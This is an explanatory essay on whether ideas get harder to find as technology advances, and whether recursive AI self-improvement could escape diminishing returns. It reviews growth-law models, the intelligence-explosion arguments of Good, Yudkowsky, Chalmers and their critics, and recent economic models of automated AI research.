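# Do Problems Get Harder as Technology Advances, and Would Raising Intelligence Be an Exception?

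## What it means for problems to get harder

Economists who study innovation compare how much research effort goes into a technology with how fast that technology improves. In many fields, the effort has grown many times over while the pace of improvement has stayed level or dropped, a finding usually summarized as "ideas are getting harder to find." Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of components on a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

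Whether the pattern would also hold for research that raises intelligence is disputed. A more intelligent researcher, human or machine, may well be better at finding the next way to raise intelligence, whereas a better battery does not help design the next one. The researcher's advantage might or might not keep up with the growing difficulty. Much of the dispute depends on what "harder" means and how to measure it.

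### Three senses of "harder"

Economists who say that problems get harder mean that the same proportional improvement takes more work over time. For example, making a technology 10 per cent better takes more work today than the previous 10 per cent improvement did.

People also say that problems get harder when they mean the set of unsolved problems. Researchers solve the ones they can, which removes the easier problems and leaves the rest harder on average. This would happen even if no individual problem got harder.

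Any given problem tends to get easier as technology advances. A seventeenth-century astronomer needed months of hand calculation to produce a table of planetary positions that a laptop can now produce in moments.

Astronomers today have far better instruments than their predecessors, but the problems left to solve are far harder. Whether astronomy speeds up or slows down depends on which has changed more. A short forum post, *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, argues that if growing difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had every easy discovery still ahead of them. Progress has instead accelerated over the long run, so the post concludes that people's ability to find ideas generally grows faster than the difficulty of finding them. The post counts total effort as part of that ability, along with efficiency, so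 the long acceleration doesn't show whether a fixed number of researchers would have kept pace.

### Research productivity

Economists separate effort from difficulty by measuring *research productivity*, the proportional improvement that researchers obtain per unit of effort. They usually measure effort as the number of researchers, or as research spending divided by a researcher's wage, so that higher salaries do not count as more effort.

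*The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports that income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Suppose that 100,000 researchers produce that growth in one generation and 200,000 in the next. Annual growth per thousand researchers falls from 0.02 percentage points to 0.01, so research productivity has halved even though growth hasn't slowed. Steady growth therefore doesn't show that problems have stayed equally hard. To tell whether a slowdown means they have become harder, we also need to know whether research effort shrank.

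### The growth law

The standard way to write this down comes from the economist Charles Jones. Growth models of the early 1990s, the best known of them by Paul Romer, assumed that a fixed number of researchers would produce the same percentage growth for ever. Double the researchers in such a model and the growth rate doubles too. With a growing population, the growth rate would itself have to grow exponentially, as Jones (1998), in *Growth*, pointed out, and nothing of the kind happened in the twentieth century. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had already proposed a modified version that fits the record. In the notation now common it reads:

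rate of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the overall pace. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). This rate rises with research effort and, when β is above zero, falls as the technology advances.

The exponent λ measures the *stepping-on-toes effect*, the loss when many researchers work at the same time and duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures the *fishing-out effect*, how quickly further proportional improvements become harder to find.

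Proofreading shows both effects. Suppose a long manuscript's quality is scored by the average number of words between errors. One reader removes half the errors in an evening, which doubles the score. A second reader working on the same pages that evening would catch many of the same misspellings, so stepping on toes means that two readers together achieve less than twice as much as one. If λ is 1, there is no such loss; if λ is 0.5, doubling the readers raises the pace by only about 41 per cent. Fishing out appears the next evening, when the glaring misspellings have gone and wrong dates and missing negatives remain. Removing half of these errors might take the same reader two evenings. If β is 0, every doubling of the score takes the same effort; if β is 1 and there is no duplication, each doubling takes twice the effort of the one before.

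More generally, keeping the percentage growth rate steady requires multiplying research effort by 2^(β/λ) each time the technology doubles. Jones estimates that β is about 0.2 for computer chips and, assuming λ is 1, about 3 for the productivity of the whole American economy. If λ is 1 in both cases, the chip industry must increase its research effort by about 15 per cent for every doubling, while the economy must multiply its effort by eight. "Ideas are getting harder to find" describes both cases, so we also need the value of β to know how much harder.

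In this law, constant research effort keeps improving the technology even when β is large, though the percentage growth rate keeps falling. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that this endless improvement is only a by-product of the equation's simple form. A real technology can reach a ceiling, which the equation doesn't include.

Either effect, or both, could cause a measured fall in research productivity. If β is 0, so that nothing is getting harder, and λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would still cut the improvement per researcher by about 29 per cent through duplication alone. Anyone who estimates β from historical data must therefore assume a value for λ or find separate evidence about it.

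### Why raising intelligence might differ

In the growth law, A is what the research improves and L is the effort put into improving it. For most technologies, A has only a weak influence on L. Research that raises intelligence is unusual because intelligence is also its main input.

The British statistician I. J. Good based a prediction on this. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He thought there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) and many other works quote this passage. Good expected ultraintelligent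 machines to design all later machines.

Good wrote about machines, but his reasoning applies to anything that improves thinking. *Intelligence augmentation* is any deliberate increase in the problem-solving ability of people or machines. For people, writers discuss methods such as genetic engineering, drugs and brain-computer interfaces. For machines, the usual term is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found definitions of this term ranging from any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include almost every technology so far, to one that has fully automated its own improvement. Ord uses the term broadly, including cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon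 fade. This broad sense is more useful because it leaves open how strong the feedback is.

People have used their discoveries to make further discoveries for thousands of years. Farming fed more thinkers, and computers help engineers design computers. Yudkowsky argues that raising intelligence would be different, because none of these earlier discoveries let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the basic procedures by which they think. An AI system could in principle be changed in all three ways, with larger models, faster chips and better algorithms. If so, the past record of diminishing returns comes from a period when researchers' own minds stayed roughly fixed, and it may be a poor guide to what happens when those minds change too.

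Schooling is a partial counter-example because it improves researchers, and Jones asks whether growth in their quality could replace growth in their number. Suppose each year of education makes a researcher 5 per cent more productive, and every researcher gets 20 years of it. Researchers as a group then become more productive by a fixed multiple, but only once. For education to drive exponential growth on its own, people whose parents had twice the skills would have to learn twice as much per hour of study, and Jones finds essentially no evidence for that. Similarly, a single gain from intelligence augmentation, however large, would multiply the rate of discovery once, and that higher rate would still be subject to the fishing-out effect. Intelligence augmentation would be an exception to the general pattern only if each gain made the next one easier by enough to outweigh the added difficulty.

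Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the explosion need not follow if returns diminish fast enough or if a bottleneck limits the feedback. Economists have since written versions of the growth law in which AI supplies the research effort, and in these the outcome depends on λ and β.

### How the answer depends on the scale

All of this assumes that we can measure the size of an improvement. This is easy for chips, because we can count transistors, but even there the conclusion depends on whether we use absolute or proportional gains. Going from one million transistors to two million is one doubling, and so is going from one billion to two billion. With β at 0.2, the later doubling takes about four times the research effort but adds a thousand times as many transistors. Chip research therefore became much less productive in doublings per researcher,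 but about 250 times more productive in transistors added per researcher. DeLong (2017), in *Should-Read*, raised this problem when the study by Bloom and colleagues first circulated. He agreed that ideas are getting harder to find in the specification they adopted, but asked why that specification should be the benchmark.

Economists disagree about whether productivity in the economy as a whole grows linearly or exponentially. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that across countries and periods, total factor productivity, the part of output that economists cannot attribute to more labour or capital, rises by a similar amount each year, rather than by a similar percentage as is usually assumed. A commenter in the online *Discussion on Thomas Philippon’s paper on TFP growth being linear* reported a critique that exponential models do better over longer periods, and that linear models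 win in recent data mostly because of how the models treat random error. Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, returned to the American data with a Bayesian method that gave linear growth a low prior probability, and it still came out ahead. Research became harder on either scale, because American research effort grew many times over while the yearly gains stayed about the same, so there was less gain per researcher. A β of 3 also implies this, since any value above 1 means that even absolute gains become harder to achieve. The choice of scale therefore affects only how steeply research productivity fell in the American economy, whereas for chips it determines whether research productivity rose or fell.

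Intelligence has no unit that can be counted the way transistors can. Chess comes closest to having an agreed measure, the Elo rating. Chess programs have gained Elo points at a roughly steady rate, and this progress can be described as either linear or exponential. Some authors conclude that it is merely linear, because they look at the rating itself. An Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, and Ord explains that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. On the usual scale, a 400-point gain multiplies the odds by ten. A program that starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 400 points a decade will have odds of 10 to 1 after ten years, 100 to 1 after twenty and 1,000 to 1 after thirty. Its progress is linear in Elo points and exponential in the odds of winning, and Ord sees no clear reason to call either one the true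 description. Measuring progress as a percentage of an Elo rating doesn't settle the question, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary.

General measures of AI capability have the same problem, but worse. Researchers do not agree on what intelligence is, and even a complete ranking of AI systems from least to most intelligent would not establish how large the gaps between them are. The same progress can show rising returns on one reasonable scale and falling returns on another. In the proofreader's manuscript, for example, going from one error in a hundred words to one in two hundred doubles the distance between errors but raises the share of correct words only from 99 to 99.5 per cent. Removing the last error makes the distance infinite but raises the share only to 100 per cent. Ord gives the same warning about a widely used measure of AI progress, the length of task that a system can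 complete. It could in theory go to infinity while the system still lacked abilities that the tasks never tested.

Some conclusions do not depend on the choice of scale. A quantity grows without limit by some finite date if and only if its logarithm does. For milder growth, the choice of scale can change the conclusion, including whether growth is faster than exponential.

Recent models of self-improvement mostly avoid the problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. *Algorithmic efficiency* is the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability, so doubling it means the same chips can do twice as much AI work of the same quality. This makes it possible to estimate λ and β for AI research. But as Ord says, such a model describes a growing supply of equally able researchers and leaves out the case Good had in mind, in which each researcher is cleverer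 than the last.

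## Arguments over whether self-improvement is an exception

Most of the debate about self-improvement, the case Good had in mind, has been informal. Philosophers, AI researchers and bloggers disagree about how much more intelligence each gain would make possible. They also disagree about whether we can learn the answer from fields where the researchers themselves did not become more intelligent.

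### The chain reaction

Yudkowsky introduces the problem with a nuclear reactor. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces in this way. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, and the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1. The physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first artificial reactor to pass that point, in Chicago in 1942. It reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down.

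In self-improvement, k would be the size of each improvement divided by the size of the one that made it possible. Suppose an AI system makes itself 10 per cent better at AI research, and this lets it find a further 5 per cent improvement that it could not have found before. Then k is 0.5, and if it stays at 0.5, the gains will soon become negligible.

The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each round takes. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons in Fermi's reactor emerged late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been only 0.9946. If the immediate neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, Ord shows that AI capability cannot grow to infinity by a finite date unless the time each round of self-improvement takes shrinks rapidly towards zero.

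Yudkowsky doesn't offer the reactor as evidence, and research differs from it in important ways. An intelligent system would look for a way around whatever was slowing it down, whereas uranium doesn't push a control rod back out. The forum essay *Why AI may not foom* ("foom" is slang for a sudden intelligence explosion) objects that a run of insights doesn't have to either die out or explode. A system with no quick insights left could fall back on a slower, more thorough search. Also, k would change along the way, since using up the easy ideas lowers it and better tools may raise it.

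With those warnings, Yudkowsky sets out three cases. If k is well below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to the kind of steady exponential growth the world economy already has. If k is far above 1 and each round is short, there is an intelligence explosion, which is what he expects.

### Reinvesting in better minds

Yudkowsky's main reason for treating self-improvement as an exception is that an AI system could reinvest its gains in its own mind, which people have never been able to do. A laboratory that wants more research done can hire more people, but it can't hire someone with a brain three times the usual size. Yudkowsky argues that the options people lack are the more valuable ones. In his informal ranking, extra minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most. A processor ten times as fast can do the work of ten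 slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the ten can't always match the fast one, because some steps depend on the results of others. Similarly, no number of chimpanzees could do the work of a human engineer.

The growth law gives this some support, because a single faster researcher would avoid the stepping-on-toes effect. Past growth relied heavily on adding researchers, so it may well understate what faster or better minds could do. But the argument doesn't show by how much. Yudkowsky concedes that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions, and it doesn't specify how fast the problems get harder.

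Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with computer chips. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then start running on those computers themselves. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, the one after that takes 4.5, and all later doublings happen within 36 months of the start. Yudkowsky doesn't believe the 36-month figure, because physical limits would intervene, but he thinks the calculation contains an important hint.

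The calculation assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Yudkowsky responds that if difficulty rose smoothly and steeply enough to prevent an explosion, human engineers could never have improved computers exponentially, which they did. But this follows only if the number of engineers stayed the same. It grew many times over, so past progress in chips doesn't rule out a steep rise in difficulty.

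### The proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He uses "AI+" for a system more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The first AI+ is AI₁, and its creator, human or machine, is AI₀. The difference in intelligence between them is δ. Each later system in the series must exceed its own creator by at least δ. The argument then runs:

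1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever a system in the series exists, it will create the next one, unless something such as a disaster, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban prevents it.
3. If the series continues without end, it will reach AI++.

The first premise is true by definition, and the third is hard to deny if δ is a fixed ratio. The second depends on the substantial assumption that a system significantly more intelligent than its creator can build something significantly more intelligent than anything its creator could have built. Chalmers calls this the *proportionality thesis*, under which increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". He thinks this is the most promising assumption for an opponent to challenge.

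He also describes how it might fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Together, these gains would raise intelligence only about 21 per cent above the starting point. If every generation gained the full 10 per cent, the 49th would be more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting system. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking steps reaches a limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), answered that the argument excludes shrinking steps, since each one must be at least δ. This is correct, but the objection then applies to the second premise, because if gains shrink, some system will eventually be unable to create the next one in the series.

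Chalmers notes that the thesis might need to hold for only one type of system and perhaps a hundred steps. It could also be about programming ability rather than general intelligence, provided that better programmers can write programs that are better programmers still, and that other abilities improve along with programming. But he concedes that the choice of scale matters here too, because if the argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another.

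Chalmers's thesis may be true, but his evidence for it is weak. He suggests that a fairly small advantage in design ability let Alan Turing, the computing pioneer, design a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing important. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) replies that this is a single observation from the start of the field, when the easiest discoveries were still available. The example also conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer. And Turing's machines may have had no design ability at all, so the example doesn't show a designer producing a better designer.

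Even if the thesis is true, it doesn't determine how quickly the generations follow one another. Equal percentage gains at equal intervals produce ordinary exponential growth. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, it would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. Chalmers gets a faster result by separately assuming that the later systems run on much faster hardware than human brains.

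### How the feedback could fade

Thorstad expects the gains from self-improvement to shrink because good ideas become harder to find. He argues that this applies to machines too, since the easiest discoveries run out no matter who is looking. He adds that even a slow rise in difficulty would become very large over many rounds of improvement. But the machines' research ability would also compound over those rounds.

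*Why AI may not foom* models whether an AI system that improves its own software speeds up faster than further improvements get harder. Each possible improvement has a factor by which it multiplies performance and an amount of intellectual work it takes. The system makes the improvements with the most gain per unit of work first. The essay divides this ranked list into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software. After each tier the system works twice as fast, so the doubling time stays constant if each tier takes twice as much work as the one before. Progress speeds up if the work less than doubles from tier to tier, and slows down if it more than doubles.

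In the chip example, Jones's β of 0.2 for chips means that each doubling takes about 15 per cent more work than the last. The doublings then take 18 months, 10.3 months, 5.9 months and so on, and all of them fit within about 42 months, compared with 36 if the work per doubling stayed constant. With his β of 3 for the American economy, each doubling takes eight times as much work as the last, so the first takes 18 months, the next 6 years and the one after that 24 years. Returns diminish in both cases, but only the first leads to an explosion. The model's main weakness is that it treats the list of improvements as fixed, whereas a discovery can reveal improvements that nobody could have ranked beforehand.

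*Why AI may not foom* also estimates how fast such a system would improve, but this estimate is less convincing. An AI as capable as all the world's AI researchers together would make progress at their rate. In the essay's example, the AI is the product of 80 years of research, so another year would improve it by about 1.3 per cent, and its software would take more than fifty years to double in quality. This measures quality in years of research, which assumes that progress has been linear. If human researchers had been doubling software quality every two years, the same AI would start with a doubling time of two years.

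Yudkowsky's fizzle is the extreme case. In many search problems, each further step in performance multiplies the number of possibilities to examine, so steady gains need exponentially more computing. If self-improvement works this way, an AI system that put work w into improving itself would get back only log(w). If it added this to its work and tried again, it would get log(w + log(w)), and so on. With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first two returns are 6.908 and 6.915, and after that they change only in the sixth decimal place. In the accompanying scenario, engineers build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies achieve little more than one, and employers find humans cheaper.

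The sequence stalls so quickly because it counts the score itself as the new work available. This is a mistake if the score is already a logarithm, as an Elo rating is. A score of log(w) could then represent useful output proportional to w, and the feedback would not fade at all. The same problem affects a survey Thorstad cites of five tasks, including chess, Go and weather prediction, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. The chess and Go gains were measured in Elo ratings, so they were exponential in the odds of winning. Thorstad's observation that the number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022 is stronger evidence, because few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

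In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman uses the example of an ordinary company to argue that feedback may fade. The company spends $10 million a year making widgets and $5 million on research that makes production 3 per cent more efficient. This saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes over 16 years to pay for itself. There is some feedback, but each dollar spent on research returns less than a dollar in any useful time, so the company can't use the proceeds to fund ever more research.

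The result depends heavily on the company's size. If the company spent $1 billion a year on production, the same research would save $30 million and pay for itself in two months. Yudkowsky makes this point about innovation in general, and it matters for AI because a software improvement can apply to every running copy at once, so its value grows with the number of copies. Newman finds it conceivable that superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress rapidly within months or years, but also that growing difficulty would cancel out their advantage.

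### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Feedback can also stall because one part of the process can't speed up. If a tenth of a program's running time can't be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster, even if the rest of the running time is eliminated. Thorstad expects bottlenecks of this kind in self-improvement, particularly in hardware, where progress requires mines, factories and power supplies. Newman points to the computing power needed for experiments. A hundred times as many virtual researchers would have far more ideas, but they would have to test them on about the same number of chips.

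François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, made a broader argument about bottlenecks in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that people think with their tools, books and institutions as much as with their brains, and that this environment now limits what they can solve. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, Chollet accepted that self-improvement is real but said it typically doesn't lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

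In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky tests this with a thought experiment. He guesses that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to use the same computers, progress might be 50 times faster. If they instead thought at their normal speed but had computers 1,000 times faster, he guesses that progress would be at most 5 times faster. These guesses reflect his view that brains are the main bottleneck in designing AI, whereas Chollet thinks they were never an important one.

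Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve problems in proportion to their scores. MIRI's reply was that no human has ever had a brain 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster, so the differences between people are weak evidence about minds outside that narrow range. Crivello adds in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* that many physicists had more time, better access to research and more colleagues than Einstein, who was a patent clerk when he discovered special relativity, so their circumstances were not what held them back.

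Chollet's most general argument was that general intelligence does not exist. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. But most of those problems contain no pattern. After a coin has landed heads a thousand times, a method that treats every sequence of tosses as equally likely still gives even odds on the next toss, though in the real world it would be much better to bet on heads. The theorem therefore puts no useful limit on intelligence in a world with regularities, as the MIRI reply explains.

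Physical limits will certainly stop any intelligence explosion eventually. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that the factories that make these chips cost billions of dollars. But a limit matters for this debate only if it is close. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so Yudkowsky calculates that thinking could physically run at least a million times faster than it does in the brain. The room left for improvement in software is harder to estimate, and Thorstad's evidence about transistors doesn't bear on it.

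### Steady growth and gradual feedback

Yudkowsky attributes the middle case, with k slightly above 1, to the economist Robin Hanson, though he notes that Hanson has not confirmed the description. People already use discoveries to produce resources and resources to make discoveries, and the result has been roughly exponential growth. AI systems would join this economy gradually, and no single system would contribute much compared with seven billion people. Growth would still be steady, but Hanson predicts that the time the world economy takes to double would fall from about fifteen years to between a month and a year.

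Hanson reaches this figure by imagining that companies can copy human minds as software, which would turn computers directly into skilled workers. Yudkowsky objects that the model only increases the number of minds and leaves out faster and better-designed ones, so its estimates must be too low. Hanson replies that a modeler can leave out a factor without thinking it negligible. The historical record also supports a k near 1 less strongly than it appears to, because world growth came partly from a growing population.

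Some AI researchers reject the search for a threshold. They argue that research was already self-sustaining before AI took part in it, and that AI simply makes it faster by degrees. A system that writes mediocre code speeds up AI research a little, and a better one speeds it up more. They expect AI to become good at AI research at about the same time as other skilled work, and research to become slightly faster before it becomes radically faster. Forecasters could then estimate the later acceleration from the earlier one. Opponents of this view expect sharper jumps. They argue that humans crossed some threshold that chimpanzees did not, and that a method that makes AI good at one science may make it good at all the others.

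Gradual automation could still produce a sudden change. When AI can do half the tasks in AI research, people can concentrate on the other half, which Newman compares to doubling the staff. At 90 per cent, the effect is like having ten times the staff, and by the same reasoning 99 per cent would be like having a hundred times. If automation advances by one percentage point a month, the effective staff grows fivefold in the 40 months it takes to go from 50 to 90 per cent, then tenfold in the next nine months. The rise would be slower if the last few tasks were the hardest to automate, as they may be, or if computing power were in short supply.

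### Evidence from fields without feedback

Hanson defends his forecast by taking what psychologists call the *outside view*. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year than if they think through this year's plans. Hanson likewise looks at past jumps in the rate of growth, such as those that came with farming and industry, and expects the next to resemble them. He warns that it is very easy to invent new theories about the distant future, and prefers ideas that have already worked on familiar cases.

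Yudkowsky answers with the *Lucas critique*, named after the economist Robert Lucas, which holds that a trend can break down when the process that produced it changes. Economists had observed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. This held while the American central bank was trying to restrain inflation. Once the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect it, and the relationship shifted. Similarly, human engineers produced the trend in computer chips, so it may not continue if much faster minds replace them. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would live through the time from the birth of Socrates to the death of Turing in about 21 hours. It would be strange if such minds still needed 18 months to design the next generation of chips.

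When Yudkowsky put a similar point to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, Kurzweil suggested that chip design might get harder at the same rate as the machines became smarter. That is possible, but Yudkowsky sees no reason why the two rates should match. He also complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of past cases. Kurzweil chose the trend in chips, Hanson chose economic revolutions, and an online commenter chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true.

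The older data still have some use despite the Lucas critique. If Thorstad is right that fishing out depends on the problem and not the researcher, data from fields without feedback can show how quickly difficulty tends to rise. But estimating k also requires knowing how quickly researchers would improve if their own research were improving them, which those data can't show.

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. He defines their hypothesis as accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Fast growth often stops early. For example, a well-known 1960 model of world population growth predicted that the population would become infinite by 2026. Yudkowsky argues that the alternatives also need defending, because anyone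 who denies an explosion must believe that returns are low for some particular reason.

Thorstad has the stronger case under his own definition, because no one has evidence about growth over so wide a range. His arguments are weaker against the smaller claim that AI could speed up its own development several times over before the gains ran out. That claim needs much less support, and he allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

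## Growth models of self-improvement

Economists and AI researchers have also tried to answer the question with mathematical models. Most of these models start from the growth law and assume that AI systems do the research. In the simplest version, whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether λ or β is larger. Later versions add bottlenecks, delays and other sources of feedback.

### The condition for acceleration

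In the growth law, technology improves at the rate δ × L^λ × A^(1−β). Suppose that AI systems can do AI research as well as people can and have taken over all of it. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and let C be the computing power available to run these AI researchers. Their research effort is then:

L = C × A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

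rate of improvement = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). These models usually hold C fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) does so because growth in computing power is unlikely to be part of the feedback loop over the short periods that matter here. With C fixed, the growth rate rises as A rises if λ > β, and falls if λ < β.

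Researchers often express this condition as a ratio, r = λ/β, the *returns to software research*. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. When r is above 1, a doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency. That more than doubles the supply of AI researchers, so progress accelerates. Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β. Both quantities exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but their values generally differ.

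The table compares two cases in which λ is 0.5 and efficiency initially grows at a rate that would double it in a year.

| | β = 0.4 | β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r = λ/β | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| Ord's exponent, 1+λ−β | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Growth rate after ten doublings | twice the starting rate | half the starting rate |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.2 years | 14.4 years |
| Time for the next ten | 3.6 years | 28.9 years |

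Ten doublings multiply the number of AI researchers by 1,024, but research becomes only 32 times as fast because the researchers partly duplicate one another's work. If β is 0.4, the growing difficulty slows percentage growth by a factor of 16, so the growth rate doubles overall. If β is 0.6, it slows percentage growth by a factor of 64, so the growth rate halves.

Problems get harder in both cases, so evidence that ideas are getting harder to find can't by itself rule out acceleration. A fixed number of human researchers would have slowed to a sixteenth or a sixty-fourth of their starting rate. The two values of β differ only slightly, so a confident prediction would require measuring β precisely.

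Extra computing power doesn't change the condition. Doubling C raises the growth rate by about 41 per cent in both cases, but the rate still rises or falls with A. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a model that resembles Yudkowsky's reactor. His "reproduction number" depends on how much a gain in AI ability raises later research productivity, and on how much of that benefit survives testing, review and the training of the next system. He divides the result by the rate at which progress gets harder. As with Yudkowsky's k, the threshold is 1. Hiring more staff or buying more chips can make a laboratory progress much faster without changing this number, and a laboratory just above 1 may at first look the same as one just below it. Rapid progress is therefore weak evidence that self-improvement has become self-sustaining.

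### Feedback between laboratories and industries

Feedback can also pass from one laboratory to another. Suppose a gain at either of two laboratories leads to further gains 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and 0.5 times as large at the other, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. The gains would die out at either laboratory alone, but across the two, each gain leads to further gains totalling 1.2 times its size. Burtsev shows that a whole field can pass the threshold in this way even if no laboratory would do so alone.

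Growth could also accelerate through investment in the wider economy. Jones's β of about 3 for the productivity of the American economy implies an r of only about a third, so automating research alone would not make the productivity of the whole economy accelerate. But a growing economy can spend its extra output on more AI workers and machines. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) shows that if AI can fully replace human labour, growth accelerates whenever r plus the exponent on capital exceeds 1. The exponent on capital measures how output responds to having more AI workers and machines. If it is 1, doubling them doubles output, as building a second identical factory would. With the paper's r of 0.32, any exponent above 0.68 is enough, so doubling the workers and machines would need to raise output by only about 60 per cent.

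A similar loop may have operated for much of human history. Better technology fed larger populations, which made more discoveries. The loop weakened once rising incomes no longer led to faster population growth. The records of early growth are too poor to confirm this account, but it explains why economists expect AI labour to matter so much. Companies can use their profits to build more AI workers, but not to create more people.

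Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine these routes in one model. Research in one sector, such as chip design, makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the combined feedback outweighs diminishing returns. In a simple simulation calibrated to recent trends in AI, output reached infinity within six years when software research was fully automated and 5 per cent of tasks were automated in every other sector.

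In the column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth. Automating 8 per cent would only double the steady growth rate, so the effect rises steeply near the threshold. They also find that returns have diminished more slowly in computer hardware than elsewhere, and that automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating a task in making final goods.

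These thresholds are so low partly because the basic model leaves out bottlenecks. It assumes that if AI does 20 per cent of the tasks, a tenfold increase in AI labour always multiplies output by about 1.6, however much AI labour there already is. In practice, the remaining human tasks would probably start to limit output. Davidson and colleagues think such bottlenecks are important, but the six-year calculation doesn't include them. They also warn that just above the threshold, output could take many decades to reach infinity. The simulation is therefore better evidence that explosive growth is possible than that it would take six years.

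### Measuring the loop link by link

Cunningham and colleagues break the feedback into links so that researchers can measure each one. The strength of a link is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. In the main loop, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find better algorithms faster. Multiplying the elasticities of the two links gives the strength of the loop.

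Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes AI systems 2 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up the discovery of new algorithms by 0.25 per cent. Multiplying these effects gives the loop a strength of 0.5. Efficiency also affects its own improvement directly, because past discoveries can help with later ones or use up the easy ones. In the growth law, this direct effect has an elasticity of 1−β, which is 0.6 if β is 0.4. The total is then 1.1. Acceleration requires a total above 1, so in this example AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call *self-sustaining acceleration*. If the effect of capability on discovery fell from 0.25 to 0.15, the total would be 0.9 and progress would slow, even though AI systems could keep becoming more capable.

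The self-improvement loop needs only the abilities that help with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish these "narrow" capabilities from the "broad" ones that produce value across the economy. An AI system might become very good at speeding up code, where a computer can check the result, without becoming much better at running a business or treating patients. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate for a long time with little effect on economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this division is too simple. Mathematics and much of programming are also easy to check, and skills learned there may carry over to other work.

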